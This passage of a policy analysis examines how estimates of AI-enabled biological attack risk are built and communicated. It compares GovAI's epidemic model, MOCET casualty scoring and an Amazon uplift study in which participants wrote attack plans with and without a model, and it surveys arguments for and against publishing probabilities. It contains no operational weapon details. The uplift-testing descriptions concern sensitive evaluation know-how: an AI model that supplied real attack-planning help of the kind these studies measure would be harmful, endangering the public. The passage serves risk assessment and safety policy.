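The panel's wider range of causes should raise its probability relative to GovAI's, but its higher minimum number of deaths should lower it. Correcting for the higher minimum would require knowing what share of GovAI's epidemics kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. Righetti gives a range for average severity, which isn't enough to work out that share.

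The two sources also aren't independent. Righetti used the panel's answers about perseverance, laboratory success and intent when choosing his parameters, and the five superforecasters who reviewed his model had taken part in the panel. He says he didn't know the panel's overall estimate when he made his own. He compared the AI scenario with the panel's closest question, where the median rose from 0.3% to about 2%, and found the results "largely similar". The similarity is mildly reassuring about the order of magnitude, but it can't validate the estimate for lone attackers.

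### Does the scenario reach "severe harm"?

GovAI concludes that the AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti multiplies the 12,000 additional expected deaths by a US government value of $8.75 million per death to get about $100 billion a year.

That total is short of "hundreds of billions", and it depends on the dollar value assigned to each death. An appendix lists values as low as $1.3 million, which would reduce the total to about $16 billion. The deaths do meet the definition's criterion of thousands of people, but so do the 2,000 deaths expected without AI help.

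The comparison also confuses severity with expected harm. OpenAI's definition describes how bad a harm would be if it happened. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people and so meets the definition, whether its probability is 1% or one in a billion. Meeting the definition puts the scenario within the scope of OpenAI's framework, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on its probability.

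Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction" and recommends targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for medicine and science.

### Scoring a model's instructions in casualties

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, try to automate the estimation of casualties from a model's answers. Their method treats a set of instructions as a series of steps that each succeed or fail. Software estimates each step's chance of success by comparing its wording with similar material from past tests. The method multiplies these chances to get the probability that every step succeeds, then multiplies that probability by the average casualties in past attacks to get a score per incident.

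They tested a small open-weight model with weakened safeguards. For one biological agent, the software estimated a 1.18% chance of success. Multiplying that by the average of about 50 casualties in past attacks, including injuries, gave a score of 0.58 casualties per incident. For one chemical weapon, the score was 18.94.

Kim and Potluri then multiply by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get 17.5 and 568 casualties a year. They do not estimate how many people would attempt an attack with each weapon. The yearly figures would be forecasts only if as many people tried each weapon as committed mass murder in 2017, and if they relied on the model's instructions. Righetti's rates of intent are uncertain, but they at least concern people who want to cause an epidemic.

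The chance of success is uncertain too. Two annotators with PhD-level training estimated it at 16.5% for the biological agent, 14 times the software's estimate. Kim and Potluri calculate that errors of about 10% in the individual steps change the final score by only about 1%, but this holds only if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If the software overestimated each of ten steps by 10%, the product would be 2.6 times the correct value.

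GovAI describes the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate and considers it more reliable for checking whether a safeguard reduces risk. That use is better because the borrowed number of attempts cancels out when the same model is scored before and after a change. But the method doesn't subtract what people could do without the model, so a positive score is not evidence of uplift.

### A pass or fail for each type of weapon

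Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights took a different approach in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets criteria in advance and reports whether a model exceeds them, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not estimate an annual probability or a number of deaths.

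Researchers recruited 527 participants with limited technical knowledge to write attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and others with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one.

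Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. Biology showed the least uplift of the four, although experts judged 19% of the sampled biology material to be at least as good as an expert's instruction.

The framework's probabilities are conditional on someone carrying out a given plan. For biology, Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with the record of 89 past plots, 23 of which led to the use of an agent.

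| Biological plans written with the model | Technical experts | Operational experts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of delivering the weapon | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Average chance of mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |

A model exceeds a threshold only if the lower of the two experts' averages does. Using the higher average or the mean of the two would have changed the biological result on mass casualties from "below" to "above". The threshold is lenient. None of the 89 plots caused 100 casualties, the scale of attack the participants had to plan, so Gupta and colleagues based it on the four plots that caused at least ten.

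| | GovAI's model | Monte Carlo Expected Threat | Threshold exceedance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Annual probability and expected deaths | Casualties per incident and per year | Pass or fail for each type of weapon |
| Number of attempts | Estimated, largely by analogy | Borrowed from US mass murders | Not estimated |
| Comparison without the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scale of harm | Epidemics with over 10,000 deaths | Average casualties in past attacks | At least 100 casualties |

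Gupta and colleagues use the 89 plots to calculate a success rate per plot, not a number of plots per year, so a model's result under the framework would not depend on how many people were planning attacks.

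## Reasons for giving or withholding a probability

A developer can sometimes decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost without knowing how likely an attack is. It only needs to know whether the safeguard would reduce the risk by more than the break-even amount, the smallest reduction that justifies the cost.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and helps prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in damage, a figure between the two estimates of COVID-19's cost that Anthropic cites. Dividing the cost by the damage gives the break-even amount:

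$50 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

The safeguard is worth having if it cuts the annual probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 200,000. In GovAI's main scenario, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker by 0.85 percentage points, which is 1,700 times that threshold. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the safeguard is worth having if it removes about 6% of the added risk. People whose estimates of the probability differ widely can therefore agree that the safeguard is worth having.

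Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that information has no value if it can't change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate. By that standard, a developer has little reason to pay for a careful estimate before choosing a cheap filter, but more reason to do so before choosing a more expensive measure, because the estimate could change that decision.

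| Annual cost of the measure | Break-even cut in annual probability | Share of GovAI's estimated increase it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 in 200,000 | 0.06% |
| $5 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 6% |
| $50 billion | 1 in 200 | 59% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 | More than all of it |

If a measure costs $5 billion a year, a hundredfold error in GovAI's estimate would reverse the decision, because the measure would cost too much even if it removed all the added risk. The break-even argument is therefore a good reason to leave out a probability when defending a filter, but a poor one when defending a halt to development or a ban on most biology queries, because the lost research could be worth a great deal.

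Pinker (2005), quoted in an appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), calls weighing the costs and benefits of a defence without an assessment of likelihood "a meaningless exercise". This is slightly too strong, because a break-even calculation replaces the likelihood estimate with an easier comparison. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguard meets the break-even threshold.

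### When the harm has no limit

The break-even amount shrinks as the possible harm grows. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the harm would be about $70 quadrillion at GovAI's figure of $8.75 million per death. A measure costing $1 trillion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the annual probability by 1 in 70,000, a change far too small to detect.

Some people also count the future generations who would never be born. If that makes the harm unlimited, any reduction in its probability justifies any sacrifice. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

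Arguments based on extreme severity can support opposite policies. Restricting AI in biology might prevent an engineered pandemic, or it might delay a vaccine that would have stopped one. If the harm is unlimited, even a tiny chance of either outcome outweighs any ordinary drawback, and the only way to choose is to judge which outcome is more likely. An author who relies on extreme severity therefore needs a judgement about likelihood more than other authors do.

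### Whether anyone can justify the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that forecasters can't justify their probabilities to a sceptic. They describe three ways to try. An insurer uses records of similar events, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. An astronomer can use a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The third way is personal judgement, which is all a forecaster has without good records or a good model, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities guesses.

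A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's probabilities for rare events are accurate. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. One reports it exactly, and the other never gives a figure below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

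They also expect estimates to be too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. An unsure forecaster also has a reason to report the upper end of a range, because one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens.

They are writing about human extinction caused by AI, which they consider unlike anything in the past. Biological attacks have more precedent, since GovAI could base parts of its model on records of epidemics and past plots. But no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, and the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel earned their reputations by forecasting much more common events. The argument about track records therefore applies to them almost in full.

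Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can explain, though they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on their essay replied that if the forecasts are this poor, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident either that restricting AI development would do more harm than good.

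In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a large assessment that tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism in detail. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found serious faults in it. Mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted some results, and the models were far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour. DHS replied that some of the criticism, about the assessment's scope and how it presented its conclusions, went well beyond a review of methods.

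Only the last of those faults is a problem for probabilities in general, because analysts can correct a mistake and simplify a model. The National Research Council proposed other ways to assess the risk, so its review is a stronger argument for better estimates than for giving none.

### Attackers who respond to the analysis

Brown and Cox develop the objection that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, may respond to risk assessments. If defenders publish a ranking of five possible attacks and the attacker avoids the two they expect most, publishing the ranking makes it wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defenders rank as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

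Secrecy doesn't fully solve this, because attackers may know things that defenders don't. In one of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of past type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, so a defender would strengthen defences against A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A. Better defences against A would therefore push attackers towards B, which works better for them. In a rejoinder, Brown and Cox add that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" in such a case.

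The closest parallel in AI is a person who switches models. A developer may calculate that its new filter prevents nine in ten attempts, but the total risk falls by much less if most of the people it stops can use a competitor's model. This is a good reason to distrust a calculation that assumes attackers won't change their behaviour.

The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to withhold an overall probability. Brown and Cox's examples concern rankings of particular attacks, which could help someone choose a target. Learning that the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3% gives an attacker almost nothing to act on. The belief that AI makes attacks easier could encourage attempts, as GovAI assumes in its model, but a warning without a number can spread that belief just as well.

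Brown and Cox's own remedy also uses probabilities. They recommend listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the action with the best worst-case result. In another of their examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success against target A and a 60% chance against target B. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. The table shows the expected deaths calculated from their figures.

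| What the attacker can learn before choosing | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether an attack on either would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B is best if the attacker can learn nothing. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn should protect both, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. The defender needs some numbers to reach this answer, but doesn't have to choose a single probability of attack.

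### Ranges, assumptions and forecasts that people can score

Giving a range partly addresses the complaint that probability estimates are unreliable. GovAI's 90% interval for the main AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, which shows GovAI's uncertainty more clearly than a word like "low" would. Even a range this wide can be useful. The $50 million safeguard would be worth its cost anywhere in that interval if it removed even 1% of the risk, but the $50 billion measure would be worthwhile only towards the upper end.

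Stating assumptions lets critics dispute a particular premise. GovAI published a calculator that lets readers replace GovAI's values with their own. A reader who thinks GovAI overestimates the number of people who would attempt an attack can enter a lower figure and see how the estimated deaths change. Readers can't do this with the statement that AI "could materially increase" the likelihood of an attack.

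Forecasters can also be scored on intermediate events that happen often or soon. The panel forecast when AI would match a top team of virologists, and there were later forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial. Both were badly wrong, and the errors showed which assumptions needed revision. Anthropic also estimated how often there would be highly effective, publicly known ways around its filters, and an outside auditor could check that estimate within a year.

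Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because such milestones are neither unique nor rare. They would still deny that predicting milestones accurately proves skill at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. That seems right, but a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about the steps towards an attack should be trusted less about the attack itself, so scoring forecasts can at least identify bad estimates.

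### What authors have said about their reasons

Authors may also worry about seeming more precise than they are, about legal trouble, or about helping an attacker. They have stated some of these reasons, but others are guesses about their motives.

| Possible reason | What authors have said | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| False precision | OpenAI found it difficult to turn test results into a calibrated risk threshold. Google DeepMind calls estimates of expected harm "highly uncertain". | That this is why they don't publish even a wide range |
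| Misuse of detail | OpenAI and GovAI withheld technical details that could be dangerous. | That an overall probability would also be dangerous |
| Legal exposure | xAI gave no reason for dropping its numerical test limit after California's law took effect. | That companies avoid numbers because a regulator or court could hold them to one |

False precision is a real concern, but authors guard against it unevenly. Several give death tolls or economic losses from COVID-19 to two significant figures, although nobody knows how closely an attack would resemble that pandemic. Authors who accept a rough figure for severity should also accept a rough range for likelihood.

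The need for secrecy is an even weaker explanation for withholding a probability. Secrecy may make an estimate harder for outsiders to check, but it doesn't prevent an author from stating one. GovAI kept its dangerous details private and still published its totals.

Legal exposure is a plausible reason for companies to withhold probabilities, since precise promises are easier to challenge than vague ones. But California's law doesn't regulate think tanks, so it can't explain why they also leave out probabilities, and it can't explain omissions from before it took effect in January 2026. At most, the law strengthened a habit that companies already had.

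### A forecast that time has tested

Another fear is that readers will take a number too seriously, and a 2005 survey suggests that they do. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, asked 132 security experts how likely various attacks were, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported separate answers for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and a combined figure for all four. The biological question was about a major terrorist attack that "inflicts numerous fatalities".

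| | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, average answer | 19.7% | 32.6% |
| Biological attack, median answer | 10% | 20% |
| Any of the four kinds of attack | "as high as 50%" | "as much as 70%" |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024 and concludes that the experts predicted poorly. That is too harsh on the median answer for biology, because a 20% chance of an attack leaves an 80% chance of no attack. The outcome does count heavily against the four experts who put the ten-year chance of a biological attack at 97% or more. It also counts against the combined figure, because if the risk had stayed at 50% every five years, the chance of reaching 2020 without any attack would have been about 13%.

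The experts also disagreed so widely that many of them had to be far from the truth whatever happened. Some answered 0% for the biological attack within ten years, and others answered 100%. An unusually large number of answers to the eight questions about attacks fell between 50% and 59%. Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts wrote 50%, which people often use to mean that they don't know.

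The origin of the combined figures is unclear. Lugar didn't ask the experts for them, and Booker and colleagues couldn't reproduce them from the averages or medians. Treating the four risks as independent and combining the medians gives 48% and 67%, suspiciously close to 50% and 70%. Lugar wrote that this method was invalid because the risks are connected. But if whatever makes one kind of attack more likely also makes the others more likely, the method gives an upper limit, which would fit the words "as high as".

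Reports of the survey soon dropped these qualifications. Fox News led with the 50% figure. Pinker's paper misreported the chance of a nuclear attack "somewhere in the world" as the chance of one on the United States. Twenty years later, GovAI's study still described the 50% as the experts' own estimate. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, of which 94 gave figures from it, but only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Lugar's staff had emphasized the percentages because they expected the figures to attract the press.

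An author has good reason to fear this kind of treatment. But the survey's numbers also made its errors visible. If Lugar had written only that terrorists could carry out a major biological attack, readers could not have judged from twenty years without one whether the experts had exaggerated.

### Probability neglect

Some authors may leave out likelihood because a vivid outcome makes it seem unimportant to them or their readers. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

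The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty, and the median answer rose from $1 for a 1% chance to $18 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10. People would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as a 1% chance of the penalty, but when the chance was 99%, they would pay less to avoid the shock.

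Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Some read a plain description and others a gruesome one. Making the cancer ten times as likely raised the average payment by 173% after the plain description and by 81% after the gruesome one. The difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment supports his theory less strongly than the one with shocks.

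Publishing a probability may not help readers much by itself. In a study that Sunstein describes, people who saw only one risk offered about the same amount for insurance whether it was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. They had little sense of what the numbers meant. Comparing a risk with familiar ones helps more, though in another study people needed a great deal of such information before a strong emotional reaction weakened.

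Sunstein also gives advice that could explain some warnings about AI. He writes that a government that wants people to worry more about a real danger should describe the worst case and not emphasize statistics. Someone who believes that the world is neglecting biological risk has the same reason to begin with the deaths from COVID-19. Any claim that a particular author did this deliberately would be a guess, and the effect on readers would be the same if the author, like the readers, had neglected probability.

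Sunstein adds in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that terrorists exploit people's tendency to neglect probability, producing fear that may greatly exceed the expected harm. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues challenge his account of public fear and argue that people's cultural values shape what they see as dangerous. On that view, someone who fears an engineered virus more than a deadlier everyday risk isn't necessarily ignoring the odds, and may care about who imposed the risk and why.

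### Thinking in possibilities

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends thinking about worst cases in *Worst Cases* (2006). He contrasts probabilistic thinking, which is about how likely a disaster is, with possibilistic thinking, which is about what would happen if it happened. Clarke wants organisations to do both. He objects that officials often use a low probability as a reason not to think about a disaster at all, and are then unprepared when one happens.

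The argument for planning without a probability is strong. A hospital that asks what it would do with ten times its usual number of patients may discover that it has too few ventilators or no way to isolate people, whether the annual chance of an epidemic is 1% or 0.01%. The same method helps a developer decide which misuse to test for, and OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "plausible" works similarly.

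Sunstein's position is closer to Clarke's than it first appears. He criticizes people who neglect probabilities they know or could find out, but he accepts that when nobody can assign a probability, people might do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The two would probably disagree most about biological risk from AI, where people can assign probabilities but have little confidence in them.

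Possibilistic thinking is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because there is always another disaster to imagine. It can also mislead if an audience mistakes a worst case for a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg's critique of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise for US officials about a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. One case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection at the higher rate and 27 at the lower. An exercise may reasonably use the higher rate to test a system's limits, provided that nobody then cites the result as a forecast.

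### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Many authors use words as a compromise between giving a number and saying nothing about likelihood, but people can read very different odds into the same words. In 1951, a US intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the report took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

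Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed a fixed range of odds for each term. But readers don't always use the definitions they are given. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. When Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from its reports, many chose figures much closer to 50%, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the range next to the word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

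Harris and Corner (2011) found that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a more serious event. A reader may therefore think an "unlikely" pandemic is more probable than an "unlikely" train delay. An author who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" to reassure readers may leave them with a higher estimate than intended.

The standard scales also don't go low enough for biological catastrophes. US intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for a chance of 20% to 45%, "very unlikely" for 5% to 20% and "almost no chance" for 1% to 5%. The expert panel's baseline of 0.3% a year is below the bottom of the scale. If Anthropic meant "very low" as one in 10,000 and a reader took it as 5%, their estimates would differ by a factor of 500 without either of them knowing it.

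A US congressional commission was clearer. Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*, quotes its warning that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. This forecast has a deadline and a probability above 50%, but the event is loosely defined. In April 2013, someone sent letters containing ricin to President Barack Obama and a senator. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether those letters count as such an attack, so a precise likelihood is of little use unless the event is also well defined.

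People can also disagree about a probability given as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe and called that optimistic. They think the figure is about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic. Because Khan gave a number, readers could at least see that the dispute was about how much risk is acceptable, which the word "optimistic" alone would have hidden.

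### From a tolerable risk to a test result

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. California's law on frontier AI uses a similar number of casualties but specifies no frequency, and the EU's Code of Practice lets companies estimate probability in words.

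In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose something similar for AI developers. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, and use them to help set capability thresholds. They advise companies to continue relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions about particular models, because estimates of risk are still so unreliable.

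GovAI's model can convert a limit on risk into a limit on capability. Suppose a government decided that AI may add at most 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In the model, each one-point rise in the percentage of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to that probability, if nothing else changes. The government's limit would therefore allow AI to raise the graduates' success rate in a trial by at most 1.6 percentage points.

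That figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how many graduates would try. The permitted increase would be 16 points at the lower end of GovAI's range for intent and 0.16 points at the upper end. A trial the size of Active Site's could probably detect an increase of 16 points but would have almost no chance of detecting one of 1.6 points.
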